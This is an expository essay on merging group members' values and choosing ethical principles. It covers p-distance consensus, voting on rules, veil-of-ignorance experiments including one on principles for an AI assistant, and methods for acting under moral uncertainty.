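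Even a well-chosen p can't help when members mean different things by the same word. In Abia and colleagues' example, two people both put security first but disagree about guns. Suppose all five members of a group prefer security to tradition at 0.8. Under security, three judge carrying a gun at +0.9 and two at −0.9. Under tradition, all five judge it at +0.3.

At p = 1, the merged judgement under security is +0.9, so the two opponents of guns see their favourite value ranked first but counted in favour of guns. At p = ∞, the merged judgement is 0, which none of the five members holds. Security then has no effect on the result, which depends only on tradition and comes to 0.2 × 0.3 = +0.06, although every member ranks tradition below security.

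Abia and colleagues suggest several ways to handle different readings of a value, besides agreeing on a definition beforehand. The designer can merge only the values that members read in reasonably similar ways, and accept an incomplete result. The group can produce several consensuses, one for each cluster of readings. Or the designer can split a value such as security, so that members rank "public security" and "private security" separately. Splitting the value reveals the disagreement about its meaning as a difference in priorities, which the formula can at least represent.

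Their most ambitious proposal, Minimal Decision Divergence, would instead measure the distance between two value systems by how differently they rank the available actions, or by the difference between the choices that follow from those rankings. The consensus would be the value system whose decisions are closest to the members' own. In a participatory budget, for example, each resident's values would lead to a different list of funded projects, and the aim would be a list as similar as possible to all of them.

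An invented case shows why this could matter. Two residents are considering a heritage festival. The first has a preference of 0.9 for tradition and 0.1 for hedonism, and thinks the festival is great fun (+1) but slightly cheapens old customs (−0.2). The second has the reverse preferences, and thinks the festival is admirably traditional (+1) but rather dull (−0.2). Each resident's verdict is 0.9 × (−0.2) + 0.1 × 1 = −0.08, so both oppose the festival. For every p above 1, merging gives the group a preference of 0.5 for each value and a judgement of +0.4 under each. The group's verdict is therefore +0.4, so the festival goes ahead despite their opposition.

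Under Minimal Decision Divergence, the festival would be rejected. The method would also bring the distance closer to welfare, because residents have to live with the decisions. However, many value systems lead to rejecting the festival, so the method may determine what to do without determining which values justify it. The five members who disagree about guns would still need a rule for weighing three against two, and Abia Alonso and colleagues leave open whether to add up the differences or give more weight to large ones. They recommend the approach for small sets of actions, with sampling for larger ones, and list building such a method as future work.

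### What combining principles can mean

Saying that a method combines several ethical principles can fairly mean that it gives weight to more than one way of distributing disagreement, usually by keeping both the total and the largest disagreement small. "Balancing total against maximum disagreement" would describe this accurately. A designer who calls the result a combination of utilitarian and Rawlsian ethics would also have to show that the measured disagreements correspond to losses of welfare or primary goods on a common scale, and explain what the members' weights represent.

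The distinction matters most when members state their principles. Someone who says that a group should protect its worst-off members may be thinking of the poor or the sick, but setting p high would instead protect whoever holds the most unusual opinion.

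## Letting the members choose the principle

Each member can name an ethical principle, and the multi-principle formula can include all of them in the calculation. Or the members can settle on a single principle for everybody, through a vote or a calculation such as HCVA.

Pooling includes every principle in the formula, but some may not affect the result. Suppose the six members who compared tradition with security each support either p = 1 or p = ∞, and the re-weighted formula weights each principle by its number of supporters. With one or two supporters of p = ∞, the consensus would stay at 0.3. Three would move it to 0.4, and four or more would move it to 0.5, the purely egalitarian answer. A majority vote on the principle would give the same results except when the group split evenly.

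Manski (2025), in *What is the general Welfare?*, argues that economists who evaluate policies should ask people what they consider fair and use their actual preferences, including their differing views on equity. Economists usually guess what a society considers fair, and most add up people's utilities and assume that people care only about their own. Manski quotes the economist Marc Fleurbaey's reason for leaving out feelings such as altruism and jealousy, which is that the allocation of resources would otherwise depend on how benevolent or malevolent a population happened to be. Manski accepts that some people want to increase inequality, so a group that lets its members choose the principle has to decide whether it would honour that wish.

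Delegation also requires members to be able to state a preference between principles, keep to it when their circumstances change, and report it truthfully. They should accept the resulting decision more readily than one based on a designer's choice, or there would be little reason to ask them.

People's behaviour is a poor guide to which ethical principle they favour, so it is better to ask them. Manski proves that, under certain conditions, people's everyday choices are self-centred whatever they think about fairness. The main condition is that one person's choice has a negligible effect on everybody else. For example, a wealthy resident may claim a tax deduction every year and still vote to abolish it.

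### Voting for the principle that suits one's values

A member who cares only about being close to the consensus can work out which principle to support. The table shows each member's gap under the two principles.

| Member's grade | Gap at p = 1 (consensus 0.3) | Gap at p = ∞ (consensus 0.5) | Closer under |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 | p = 1 |
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.3 | p = 1 |
| 0.3 (two members) | 0.0 | 0.2 | p = 1 |
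| 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 | Neither |
| 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.4 | p = ∞ |

In a vote between the principles, p = 1 wins four to one. The same four members would win a direct vote on whether the consensus should be 0.3 or 0.5, so voting on principles only gives the same result as voting on values.

Putting other values of p on the ballot wouldn't change the winner. The consensus for p = 1 is the median, and at least half the members are closer to the median than to any given point above or below it. When self-interested members compare a single pair of values, no other principle can beat p = 1 in a majority vote.

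Trevorrow and Ajmeri recognise this temptation. If most of the city shares Charlie's hedonism, utilitarianism serves him well, whereas egalitarianism would reduce the majority's influence. They also describe the opposite case, in which a member of a minority pretends to be more egalitarian to give his own values more influence.

No one can tell from the votes alone who is sincere. The member at 0.9 would vote for p = ∞ out of self-interest, but a committed egalitarian with the same grade would vote the same way. A vote against one's own interest, such as a vote for p = ∞ by one of the members at 0.3, is better evidence of sincerity.

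The choice of principle also affects whether members have a reason to exaggerate their values. At p = ∞, the member at 0.9 could claim a grade of 1.0 and move the consensus from 0.50 to 0.55. At p = 1, the same lie would leave the consensus at 0.3.

### A rule for choosing the rule

The four-to-one vote is decisive only if the group has already agreed to decide by majority. If it required unanimity, the member at 0.9 could block p = 1 and the other side could block p = ∞. In *Choosing How to Choose*, Barbera and Jackson (2000) trace this problem to James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock, who pointed out in 1962 that a rule for choosing a constitution must itself be chosen by another rule, and so on without end. Buchanan and Tullock largely avoided the problem by concentrating on unanimous decisions.

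One possible way to stop the regress is to ask whether a rule would choose itself. *Self‐Selective Social Choice Functions Verify Arrow and Gibbard‐Satterthwaite Theorems* (Koray, 2000) defines a rule as "self-selective" if a group that used it to choose among several rules would choose that same rule. Voters rank the rules by the options those rules would produce.

An example from Koray and Slinko (2006), in *Self-Selective Social Choice Functions*, shows that several rules can pass the test at once. Nineteen voters rank four options:

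| Number of voters | Ranking, best first |
|---|---|
| 4 | a, c, b, d |
| 4 | b, a, c, d |
| 5 | c, a, b, d |
| 6 | d, b, a, c |

- Plurality voting, which counts only first choices, selects d with six votes.
- A run-off between the two leading options selects c, which beats d by 13 votes to 6.
- A Condorcet rule selects b, because b beats each of the other options in a head-to-head vote.
- The Borda count selects a.

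Each rule selects a different option, so the voters rank the four rules exactly as they rank the four options. Plurality voting therefore selects itself, the Borda count selects itself, and so on, which means the test can't settle which rule the group should use.

A stricter test requires a rule to choose itself for any voter preferences and against any competing rules. The Borda count fails this test. Suppose two voters rank five options in the order a, b, c, d, e, and a third ranks them e, b, c, d, a. The Borda count selects b, while a dictatorship of the first voter would select a. Two of the three voters prefer a to b, so a group using the Borda count to choose between these two rules would choose the dictatorship.

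Koray proves that dictatorships are the only neutral and unanimous rules that pass the strict test. A neutral rule ignores the options' names, and a unanimous rule picks any option that everyone ranks first. Koray and Slinko show that some non-dictatorial rules choose themselves over all the remaining rivals if the constitution excludes rules that can select one option when everybody prefers another.

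These theorems are about rules that use only rankings. For the p-distance, which uses the sizes of the gaps, the test is too easy because every p passes it. By definition, the consensus for each p has the smallest distance when measured with that p, so a utilitarian judge would choose p = 1, an egalitarian judge would choose p = ∞, and a judge using any p in between would choose that p.

Koray's approach also assumes that voters care only about what a rule produces. Koray and Slinko contrast it with the work of Nicolas Houy, whose voters value rules for their own sake and may object to a dictatorship that would benefit them. Houy's assumption is closer to the idea of a principle preference in value aggregation, such as Charlie's approval of the metro plan.

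### Rules that survive a vote

Barbera and Jackson ask only whether a group would keep a rule it already had. In their model, a voting rule is the number of votes, s, needed to make a change. The rule is self-stable if no rival rule has the support of s or more voters.

California's voting rule for school bonds and taxes was unstable until 2000, because these measures needed two-thirds of the vote but a simple majority could change that requirement. That year, a ballot proposal to lower the requirement to 55% passed with 53.4% of the vote.

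A constitution can avoid this by setting one threshold for ordinary decisions and another for amendments. Barbera and Jackson prove that every society has at least one self-stable pair of thresholds, but some societies have no self-stable rule if the two thresholds must be the same. The common combination of a simple majority for ordinary decisions and two-thirds for amendments is not self-stable in some societies.

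The same reasoning can be applied to p. Suppose the six members vote out of self-interest and consider only p = 1, 2 and ∞:

- If four votes can change the principle, only p = 1 survives.
- If a change takes five votes, p = 1 and p = 2 both survive. The egalitarian setting doesn't, because every member except the one at 0.9 is closer to the consensus for p = 2.
- If a change takes six votes, all three survive, and the group keeps whichever it started with.

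The amendment threshold therefore determines much of what the members' principles were supposed to determine. Barbera and Jackson say their theory predicts which constitutions will last, not which are better.

Franz Dietrich, a social choice theorist, has proposed a way for a group to reach a decision without agreeing on a procedure. Each member names the procedure they think is right, and the group takes the decision that the largest number of those procedures lead to. Suppose the six members are deciding whether to close the old market hall, and two support p = 1, two support p = 2 and two support p = ∞. No principle has a majority, but p = 1 and p = 2 both lead to closure, so the hall closes by four to two. Members can use this method without giving up their own principles, though someone could still object to counting procedures this way.

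Barbera and Jackson argue that timing also matters, because a vote on voting rules changes nothing once the voters know which outcome they want. Suppose nine people need six votes to make a change. If six want the change, it passes, and the other three are too few to alter the rule. If only five want it, they would like to lower the threshold to five, but that also takes six votes. Barbera and Jackson therefore study votes held earlier, when people know only how likely they are to favour a change.

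### Harsanyi, Rawls and the veil of ignorance

The veil of ignorance is a thought experiment that takes this uncertainty further by having people choose the principles for their society without knowing what position they will have in it. They can't favour themselves, so they have a reason to consider everyone.

John Harsanyi and John Rawls both used the device but reached different principles. Suppose the six members know all six grades but not which grade is their own. The average gap is 0.17 with p = 1 and 0.27 with p = ∞, while the largest gap is 0.6 with p = 1 and 0.4 with p = ∞. Harsanyi's chooser has an equal chance of being anyone, so they pick p = 1, which gives the smallest average gap. Rawls's chooser prepares for the worst position, so they pick p = ∞, which keeps the largest gap as small as possible.

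Frohlich and Oppenheimer (1992) argue in *Choosing Justice* that Harsanyi and Rawls disagree because Harsanyi assumed that people are neutral towards risk, while Rawls assumed that they are strongly averse to it. *Cultural theory and political philosophy* also attributes Rawls's answer to pessimism and a dislike of unknown odds.

If risk is the only consideration, the veil doesn't remove the disagreement about p. The more a chooser fears a large gap, the higher the p they will want, so people with different attitudes to risk would still have to agree on one value.

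The veil is also harder to apply to values than to income. An experimenter can hide which income a person will receive, but the member at 0.9 knows that she cares about tradition. If the veil also hid her values, she might have no basis for judging a principle. A group could instead ask its members about principles before announcing which decisions the principles will apply to. Members would then know their own values but not whether they would be in the majority. The survey respondents in the test by Trevorrow and Ajmeri knew exactly who they were, so they had no veil of either kind.

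### Groups that chose a principle for sharing income

Frohlich and Oppenheimer thought neither philosopher could predict by reasoning alone what a group would choose, so they ran experiments. *Laboratory Results on Rawls's Distributive Justice* (Frohlich, Oppenheimer and Eavey, 1987) reported the first results. The 1992 book covers 98 experiments at universities in Manitoba, Maryland, Florida and Warsaw, where Polish researchers repeated the original design.

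The students, in groups of five, read about four principles: maximising the lowest income, maximising the average, maximising the average above a guaranteed floor, and maximising the average while limiting the gap between rich and poor. The table shows the incomes of the five classes in their practice problem. The last column is calculated as if the classes were the same size.

| Distribution | Top class | Second | Third | Fourth | Bottom class | Average |
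|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $32,000 | $27,000 | $24,000 | $13,000 | $12,000 | $21,600 |
| 2 | $28,000 | $22,000 | $20,000 | $17,000 | $13,000 | $20,000 |
| 3 | $31,000 | $24,000 | $21,000 | $16,000 | $14,000 | $21,200 |
| 4 | $21,000 | $20,000 | $19,000 | $16,000 | $15,000 | $18,200 |

Harsanyi's principle selects distribution 1 and Rawls's selects distribution 4. A floor of $14,000 leads to distribution 3, and a maximum range of $15,000 leads to distribution 2.

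The students had to pass a test on the principles before continuing. In the basic version, each student then made four practice choices, drew an income class at random, and received $1 for every $10,000 of income. The group then discussed which principle to adopt, for about 25 minutes on average, and could add its own. Adopting a principle required a unanimous vote by secret ballot. The experimenters drew the students' final pay from distributions determined by the chosen principle, again assigning income classes at random. If the group failed to agree, the experimenters picked a distribution at random.

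Of the 83 groups that needed unanimity, 76 achieved it. The seven failures were all in Poland, where the experimenters ended the session at the first deadlock instead of letting the students talk further.

The groups rarely chose either philosopher's principle. Of the 81 that made a choice, one chose to maximise the lowest income, ten chose to maximise the average, and 78% chose to maximise the average with a guaranteed minimum income. The pattern was similar in all four places. Frohlich and Oppenheimer also tried larger gaps between rich and poor, a $40 credit from which students could lose money, and instructions that never mentioned justice.

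In the recorded discussions, many students wanted nobody to go hungry but worried that too high a floor would discourage work. Many also thought a limit on top incomes was an unnecessary restriction. These views may explain why the floor was so popular.

Groups that chose the same principle set different floors. The average floor was between $10,000 and $11,300 at the three North American universities and $19,733 in Warsaw. Two groups in Maryland tied the floor to average income instead of naming a sum.

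These experiments show that small groups can discuss principles and agree on one. But the principles were about money, and the students knew that chance or an unknown task would decide their income. Members who merge their values don't face that uncertainty.

The favourite principle also doesn't correspond to any value of p. Its closest equivalent in value aggregation would minimise the total gap while keeping every gap below a ceiling. With a ceiling of 0.5, the six members would get a consensus of 0.4. The conditions in the method of Salas-Molina and colleagues could express such a ceiling, but a survey that only asks members to choose between utilitarianism and egalitarianism would never show that they wanted one.

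### A principle for an AI assistant

Weidinger, McKee and colleagues (2023), in *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems*, tested the veil in a tree-harvesting game. Each participant joined a group with three other players, who were in fact computer bots, and an AI assistant. The group's four positions ranged from severely disadvantaged to very productive. Participants chose one of two principles for the assistant: help the most disadvantaged players, or collect as many trees as possible. The second principle favoured the productive positions, where help yielded more trees.

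Some participants chose behind a veil of ignorance, before learning their position, and a control group chose afterwards. The table shows how the veil changed the odds of choosing to help the disadvantaged.

| Study | Participants recruited | Version of the game | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 239 | Basic | 9.3 |
| 2 | 890 | Basic, with a larger sample | 2.6 |
| 3 | 891 | Played in real time | 2.2 |
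| 4 | 253 | Participants knew the others were bots | 4.5 |
| 5 | 235 | Neutral labels for the principles | No significant effect |

An odds ratio of 2.6 would raise a share of 50% to 72%. The estimate for study 1 is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.7 to 37.6.

This result is compatible with Frohlich and Oppenheimer's. Weidinger and colleagues offered no mixed principle, so participants who wanted both a high total and a guaranteed minimum had to choose one or the other. The result also comes from a comparison with people who knew their position, many of whom stood to gain from the other principle.

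When a group surveys its members about principles, the wording of the question could decide which one it adopts. In Study 5, the researchers replaced the descriptions of the principles with "Principle A" and "Principle B", though participants could still see the outcomes in a chart. Without the words "most disadvantaged", the veil had no detectable effect. The sample was small, so an effect may still exist.

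After the game, the researchers also moved participants to new positions and asked whether they would choose the same principle again. The informative cases were people who had benefited from their principle before but now stood to lose by it. Among these people in study 2, 66% of those in the veil group who had chosen to help the disadvantaged kept their choice, compared with 30% in the control group. The veil made little difference among those who had chosen the highest total, with 29% in the veil group and 33% in the control group keeping their choice.

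The veil therefore made supporters of one principle more likely to keep it, but a third of them still gave it up when it no longer benefited them. In studies 4 and 5, the veil had no significant effect on whether people kept their choice.

Weidinger and colleagues also asked whether the veil works through fairness or through fear of a bad position. In study 1, references to fairness in participants' explanations accounted for 51.2% of the variation in choices behind the veil, while attitudes to risk accounted for only 6.5%. This supports the idea that people don't treat the veil merely as a gamble. But the two figures aren't fully comparable. Participants explained their choice after making it, so their explanations would match it more closely than their answers to a general questionnaire about risk. Someone who had helped the disadvantaged out of caution could still have called the decision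 fair.

Neither explanation easily accounts for the results of Study 4. Participants who knew they were playing with bots had nobody else to treat fairly, yet the veil still made them more likely to help the disadvantaged. Their references to fairness accounted for 29.8% of the variation, compared with 8.9% for attitudes to risk. They may have been following a habit of fairness that didn't depend on who would benefit.

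### Judging compromises instead of principles

Members may find it easier to judge particular compromises than to compare ethical theories. In *Intuitions of Compromise*, Moore, Choi and Levine (2024) asked people which of three health proposals was the "best compromise" for three groups of equal size, then checked which mathematical rule fitted their answers.

The main comparison was between adding the groups' benefits and multiplying them. Multiplication gives the "Nash product", a formula from the theory of bargaining that rewards even outcomes. In one scenario, the proposals reduced the average cost of a medical visit as follows:

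| Proposal | Savings for the three groups | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | $51, $1, $1 | 53 | 51 |
| Two | $1, $101, $101 | 203 | 10,201 |
| Three | $51, $51, $51 | 153 | 132,651 |

Addition selects proposal two, and multiplication selects proposal three. Moore and colleagues place both on a scale of aversion to inequality, where addition is 0, multiplication is 1, and maximising the smallest benefit is infinity.

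The researchers tested four versions of the survey, with 102 participants in each. One version showed a chart whose areas represented the sums, another showed a chart whose volumes represented the products, a third showed both charts, and the fourth showed only the numbers. The first two columns of results cover scenarios in which the rules disagreed, and the last covers scenarios in which both rules selected the same proposal.

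| Visual aid | Chose the product's proposal | Chose the sum's proposal | Chose the shared proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area chart | 76% | 12% | 73% |
| Volume chart | 67% | 18% | 64% |
| Both charts | 73% | 11% | 76% |
| No chart | 54% | 17% | 42% |

Participants favoured multiplication in every version, even when the chart represented the sums. Multiplication also did better than maximising the smallest benefit in the scenarios where those two rules disagreed. In the version without charts, however, only 42% chose the proposal that both rules supported (last column), when random guessing would have produced 33%. Many participants may have struggled with the numbers, and a survey asking people which principles they prefer would have to overcome the same difficulty.

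The result is stronger evidence of a preference for even outcomes than of a preference for the Nash product. The phrase "best compromise" may itself suggest an even split. The Nash product also depends on where the scale starts. If every saving in the example were $100 higher, proposal two would have the larger product, because 101 × 201 × 201 is larger than 151 × 151 × 151. Someone who still preferred the even split would then disagree with the Nash product.

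Moore and colleagues gave the same task to language models to see whether software could help people find compromises. They reported mainly on GPT-4, a 2023 model that newer systems have since overtaken. When the rules disagreed, GPT-4 preferred the product even more strongly than people did. When the rules agreed, it chose their shared proposal no more often than chance in most versions of the main test. A model that appears to share people's principle when the rules disagree may therefore be reaching its answers in another way. Anyone who lets a model choose a principle for a member would also need to check its answers when the rules agree.

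The choice of rule may also matter less often than these scenarios suggest. Moore and colleagues applied both rules to three existing collections of moral and social judgements and counted disagreements in about 0.7% to 1.5% of cases.

### Accepting a principle after living under it

People who agree on a principle behind a veil may feel differently once they know what it costs them. Frohlich and Oppenheimer designed a second set of experiments to study this. Groups of five again learned about the four principles, but this time they had to earn their income by correcting spelling mistakes in passages from the sociologist Talcott Parsons. The pay rose from $2.50 for five corrections to $13 for ten. The experimenters then taxed the higher earners to raise the incomes of the others as the principle required.

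Some groups chose their principle unanimously and some by majority vote. In the remaining groups, the experimenters imposed the principle that earlier groups had chosen most often. They could therefore compare students who had chosen a principle with students who had the same principle imposed on them, and any difference in satisfaction would reflect who made the choice. The students worked for three rounds. After each round, they ranked the principles again and reported how satisfied they were with their group's principle.

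Evaluating delegation requires this comparison, but the groups with an imposed principle also had no discussion. If they were less satisfied, the reason could be that they had no vote or that they had never heard the arguments. Adding groups that discussed the principles and then had one imposed on them would separate the two explanations.

A version for value aggregation would merge the members' values instead of redistributing their pay. It would also need several decisions in a row, so that members who gained from the principle in one decision could lose from it in another.

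## Weighing whole moral theories against one another

A survey that asks members to choose between utilitarianism and egalitarianism treats their answers as preferences, but a member who grades egalitarianism at 0.6 may be unsure which principle is right. Philosophers call this moral uncertainty, and people can have it even when they know all the relevant facts. The members of a government may know how much a carbon tax would cost people now and how much it would help people in the future, but not how to weigh the two.

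Someone who is unsure between several moral theories has much the same problem as a group whose members hold different ones. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord work out the parallel in detail in *Moral Uncertainty* (2020). Each theory takes the place of a member and is weighted by the person's credence in it, meaning how strongly they believe it to be correct, from 0 to 1. Each theory gives the options a ranking or a score for choiceworthiness, which is the strength of the moral reasons for choosing them. The theories can include duties and rights, which no value of p can express.

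### One decision under three theories

Suppose a person has to choose between options X, Y and Z, and has some credence in each of three theories.

| Theory | Credence | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 10 | 9 | 0 |
| B | 0.3 | 0 | 8 | 10 |
| C | 0.2 | 0 | 7 | 10 |

The person could simply follow theory A, the most credible one, and choose X. Philosophers call this rule "My Favourite Theory". Another rule is to maximise expected choiceworthiness, which means multiplying each score by the credence in its theory and adding up the results:

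- X: 0.5 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 + 0.2 × 0 = 5.0
- Y: 0.5 × 9 + 0.3 × 8 + 0.2 × 7 = 8.3
- Z: 0.5 × 0 + 0.3 × 10 + 0.2 × 10 = 5.0

This rule selects Y, which isn't the best option under any of the three theories. Someone who follows the rule and is certain that one of the theories is correct will therefore choose Y while knowing that it isn't the best option.

MacAskill and colleagues defend such choices by comparing them with choices made under uncertainty about facts. A doctor thinks a patient is equally likely to have either of two conditions. One drug cures the first condition but kills a patient with the second, another does the reverse, and a third almost cures either. The doctor knows the third drug is not the best one for this patient, but prescribing either of the others would be reckless. MacAskill and colleagues argue that moral uncertainty should be treated the same way, provided the theories'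 scores are on a common scale.

### Following the most credible theory

In 2014, the philosophers Johan Gustafsson and Olle Torpman defended a refined version of My Favourite Theory. If the most credible theory permits several options, their version uses the next most credible theory to choose between them. The rule's main attraction is that nobody has to compare scores between theories.

MacAskill and colleagues object that the result depends on how one counts theories. Suppose the person in the example learns that theory A is really two slightly different theories and gives each a credence of 0.25. Theory B, at 0.3, is now the most credible, so the choice switches from X to Z, even though both versions of A still favour X.

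Gustafsson and Torpman answer this by counting two theories as one if the person is certain never to face a situation in which the theories require different things. However, this can divide a person's credence very finely. MacAskill and colleagues imagine someone who is 98% sure that benefits to the worse-off matter more, but unsure how much more. She has 1% credence in each of 98 versions of this view and 2% in utilitarianism. The rule of following the theory with the highest credence requires her to act as a utilitarian even when all 98 versions forbid it.

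Gustafsson (2022), in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory*, considers this objection weak. If the 98 versions clearly belong together, there must be a sensible way to group theories, and the rule could include it. He still rejects the rule, because following it can be worse according to every theory in which a person has any credence.

His argument starts with someone who has equal credence in two theories and is about to read a paper that will raise her credence in one of them to, say, 60%. Afterwards she will choose between a safe option, which scores 4 under both theories, and a partisan option, which scores 5 under the theory that the paper supports and 1 under the other. My Favourite Theory always selects the partisan option. Whichever theory is true, there is a 60% chance that the paper will support it, so her expected score is 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 1 = 3.4. Always choosing the safe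 option would give her 4.

This calculation never compares one theory's scores with the other's, so a defender of the rule can't dismiss it by denying that such comparisons make sense.

### Whether theories share a scale

The expected score depends on the units of each theory's scores. Multiplying all of theory B's scores by ten doesn't change its ranking of the options or the relative size of the gaps between them, but it changes the decision. Y's expected score is now 29.9 and Z's is 32.0, so Z wins.

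Gustafsson compares weighing moral theories to exchanging currencies. Even if every theory's scores could be converted into a universal currency, a person would still need a reason to use one exchange rate instead of another, and moral theories rarely give such a reason.

MacAskill and colleagues show that an obvious way to set an exchange rate between two moral theories can give inconsistent results. Prioritarians give extra weight to benefits for the worse-off, but they agree with utilitarians that saving two similar people is twice as good as saving one. One might therefore treat saving one person as equally important under both theories. Suppose a drug would give each of two people nine more years of life, and the prioritarian measures the value of a life by the square root of its length. If both people are 16, saving one of them is worth √25 − √16 = 1 to the prioritarian and 9 to the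 utilitarian, so one prioritarian unit equals nine utilitarian units. If both are 64, one prioritarian unit equals about 16.5 utilitarian units.

Some moral theories rank actions without scoring them. On MacAskill and colleagues' reading of Kant, murder is worse than lying, and lying is worse than failing to help someone in need, but it makes no sense to ask which of the two differences is larger.

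MacAskill and colleagues argue that comparisons between moral theories are often meaningful, although several philosophers have concluded that weighing theories is hopeless. In an example from MacAskill and colleagues, Rebecca doesn't know whether pleasure or self-realisation makes a life go well. She can choose a life of pure pleasure, a life of pure self-realisation, or a life with almost all the pleasure of the first and almost all the self-realisation of the second, missing only one cocktail on the beach and one morning of contemplation. The third life is clearly the sensible choice, even though pleasure and self-realisation look like values that nobody can compare.

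Rebecca can decide without an exact exchange rate because almost any rate gives the same answer. In the three-theory example, Y has the highest expected score unless theory B's scores are multiplied by more than 6.5, so a person who can rule out such a large factor doesn't need to know the true one.

### Voting by rank

When theories only rank the options, MacAskill and colleagues recommend a Borda count that multiplies each theory's points by the credence in it.

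One example is a judge who is confident that a defendant is innocent but expects a deadly riot if she acquits him. She could convict him, order a retrial or acquit him.

| Credence | Ranking, best first |
|---|---|
| 35% | Convict, retrial, acquit |
| 34% | Retrial, acquit, convict |
| 31% | Acquit, retrial, convict |

My Favourite Theory follows only the leading theory, which here favours convicting an innocent man and leads by one point. The Borda count, which scores each option by its rank under every theory, selects a retrial, with 134 points against 96 for acquittal and 70 for conviction.

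A Condorcet rule would also select the retrial. MacAskill and colleagues reject such rules because, unlike the Borda count, they can produce a worse result by a theory's standards when someone becomes more confident in that theory. In their example, a military commander's credence in one theory rises from 1/16 to 1/4, and one Condorcet rule then replaces her original plan with another that ranks lower under that theory.

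In the three-theory example, however, the Borda count gives X, Y and Z one point each. It ignores how close Y is to X under theory A, where Y is only slightly worse. MacAskill and colleagues accept a tie when two opposite rankings have equal credence, because they consider favouring the middle option a form of risk aversion. They don't use the Borda count when the theories have meaningful scores, because it would discard the information in them.

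### Giving each theory an equal say

For theories that have scores but no common scale, MacAskill and colleagues recommend variance normalisation. The person subtracts each theory's average score from its scores and divides the results by their standard deviation, a measure of how spread out they are. This puts the theories on a common scale, as dividing by the best value does for distances in the re-weighted sum. The person then weights the new scores by credence in each theory and adds them up.

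| Method | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected score | 5.0 | 8.3 | 5.0 |
| Expected score, B multiplied by ten | 5.0 | 29.9 | 32.0 |
| Variance normalisation, with either version of B | −0.28 | 0.50 | −0.22 |

Multiplying theory B's scores by ten also multiplies their standard deviation by ten, so the change cancels out and Y wins again.

The philosopher Ted Lockhart had earlier proposed a simpler method, which gives every theory the same best score and the same worst score. It also restores Y here. MacAskill and colleagues object that it gives too much influence to theories that sort all actions into just two classes. They imagine Sophie, who could save her family by lying to a murderer. She has 99% credence in a form of utilitarianism whose scale runs from saving 10 billion lives to forcing 10 billion people to live in agony, and 1% credence in a theory that forbids lying absolutely.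 Lockhart's method matches the ends of the two scales, which makes a lie as bad under the second theory as the agony of 10 billion people is under the first, so Sophie would have to tell the truth even if her credence in the second theory were only 0.000001%.

Variance normalisation reduces this effect, because a theory that puts most actions at one end or the other of its range has a large variance for that range. MacAskill and colleagues also give a geometrical argument for variance normalisation. A theory that scores all options equally has no influence on the decision, so a theory's distance from the nearest such theory is a natural measure of its influence. For a given number of options, this distance is proportional to the standard deviation of the theory's scores.

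An option nobody would choose can change the decision, which is a weakness of the method. Suppose the person in the example could also choose W, which scores −1,000 under theory A and −1 under B and C. W ranks last under every theory, but it widens A's scale so much that Y's lead over Z under A almost disappears, and the method selects Z.

Another difficulty is deciding which options to normalise over. If a person normalises each decision separately and has only two options, every theory's scores become 1 and −1, however much is at stake. The more credible of two theories then always determines the choice, and the person who is waiting for the new paper again ends up with 3.4 instead of 4. Normalising over both of her possible decisions together would avoid that loss. But Gustafsson argues that the problem extends to variance normalisation, the Borda count and other rules that avoid comparing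 theories. If he is right, a person must either adopt an exchange rate between theories that may be arbitrary or risk choices that are worse under every theory.

### Theories with extreme stakes

Maximising expected choiceworthiness can let a theory that a person barely believes determine the decision, a problem known as fanaticism. Suppose the person in the example gives 1% credence to a fourth theory, which scores X at 1,000 and the other two options at 0, and reduces the other credences in proportion. The expected score of X rises to 14.95, well above Y at 8.2. X would still win if the credence were only 0.1% but the score were 10,000. If a theory forbids an act whatever the consequences, the act might even need an infinitely bad score, and any credence at all in the theory would then make it decisive.

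If the theories do share a scale, one can accept this result. People insure against unlikely disasters, and a small chance of a grave wrong may also deserve weight. But when the uncertainty is about facts, the same reasoning leads to strange conclusions if a tiny probability goes with an enormous payoff. The problem is therefore not peculiar to morality, but the comparison with insurance does not solve it.

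If the theories don't share a scale, it has no clear meaning to say that one has higher stakes than another, and variance normalisation removes the effect. In the example, the fourth theory would add only 0.014 to the score of X, leaving Y well ahead. MacAskill and colleagues think that fitting the rule to the information each theory provides is a satisfactory answer to fanaticism. But normalising weakens theories of rights, because it turns an absolute prohibition into a finite penalty that other theories can outweigh.

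### Parliaments and bargains

Toby Newberry and Toby Ord propose imagining a parliament in which each theory has delegates in proportion to its credence. With ten seats, theory A would have five delegates, B three and C two. The delegates negotiate as if each option's chance of winning were equal to its share of the vote. When they then vote, however, the option with the most votes wins.

This pretence gives a majority a reason to bargain. If every delegate voted for their favourite option, X and Z would each have a 50% chance. That lottery is worth 5 under each theory, whereas Y is worth 9, 8 or 7, depending on the theory. All ten delegates would therefore gain from a deal to vote for Y, and nobody has to compare units between theories.

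Hilary Greaves and Owen Cotton-Barratt have applied bargaining theory to the same problem. One standard solution measures how much better each option is, under each theory, than a failure of the talks. It raises each gain to the power of the credence in that theory, multiplies the results, and selects the option with the largest product, called the Nash product. If failure is worth 0 under every theory, the product is zero for X and Z, and √9 × 8^0.3 × 7^0.2 = 8.3 for Y. Multiplying theory B's scores by ten would roughly double every positive product, so Y would still win.

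The result depends heavily on what happens if the talks fail. If failure meant that X went ahead, A's negotiator would refuse both alternatives, because X scores 10 under theory A and neither Y nor Z scores higher. In a real negotiation, the facts often determine what happens if the talks fail, but a person deliberating alone has to invent that outcome. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt find bargaining somewhat less prone to fanaticism than maximising expected choiceworthiness, but tentatively conclude that maximising expected choiceworthiness is the better approach overall.

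### Degrees of belief and numbers of supporters

If five people in a group of ten accepted theory A, three accepted B and two accepted C, the group would have the same weights as the person in the example. But the weights mean different things and should change with different evidence.

The philosopher Pamela Robinson distinguishes three ways of handling moral disagreement when designing AI systems. A moral solution applies a moral theory or principle, largely regardless of who disagrees and why. A compromise solution uses the disagreement as input for finding a settlement. An epistemic solution treats the disagreement as evidence about which moral view is true. The methods that merge members' value systems are compromise solutions, even when the designer has moral reasons for choosing p.

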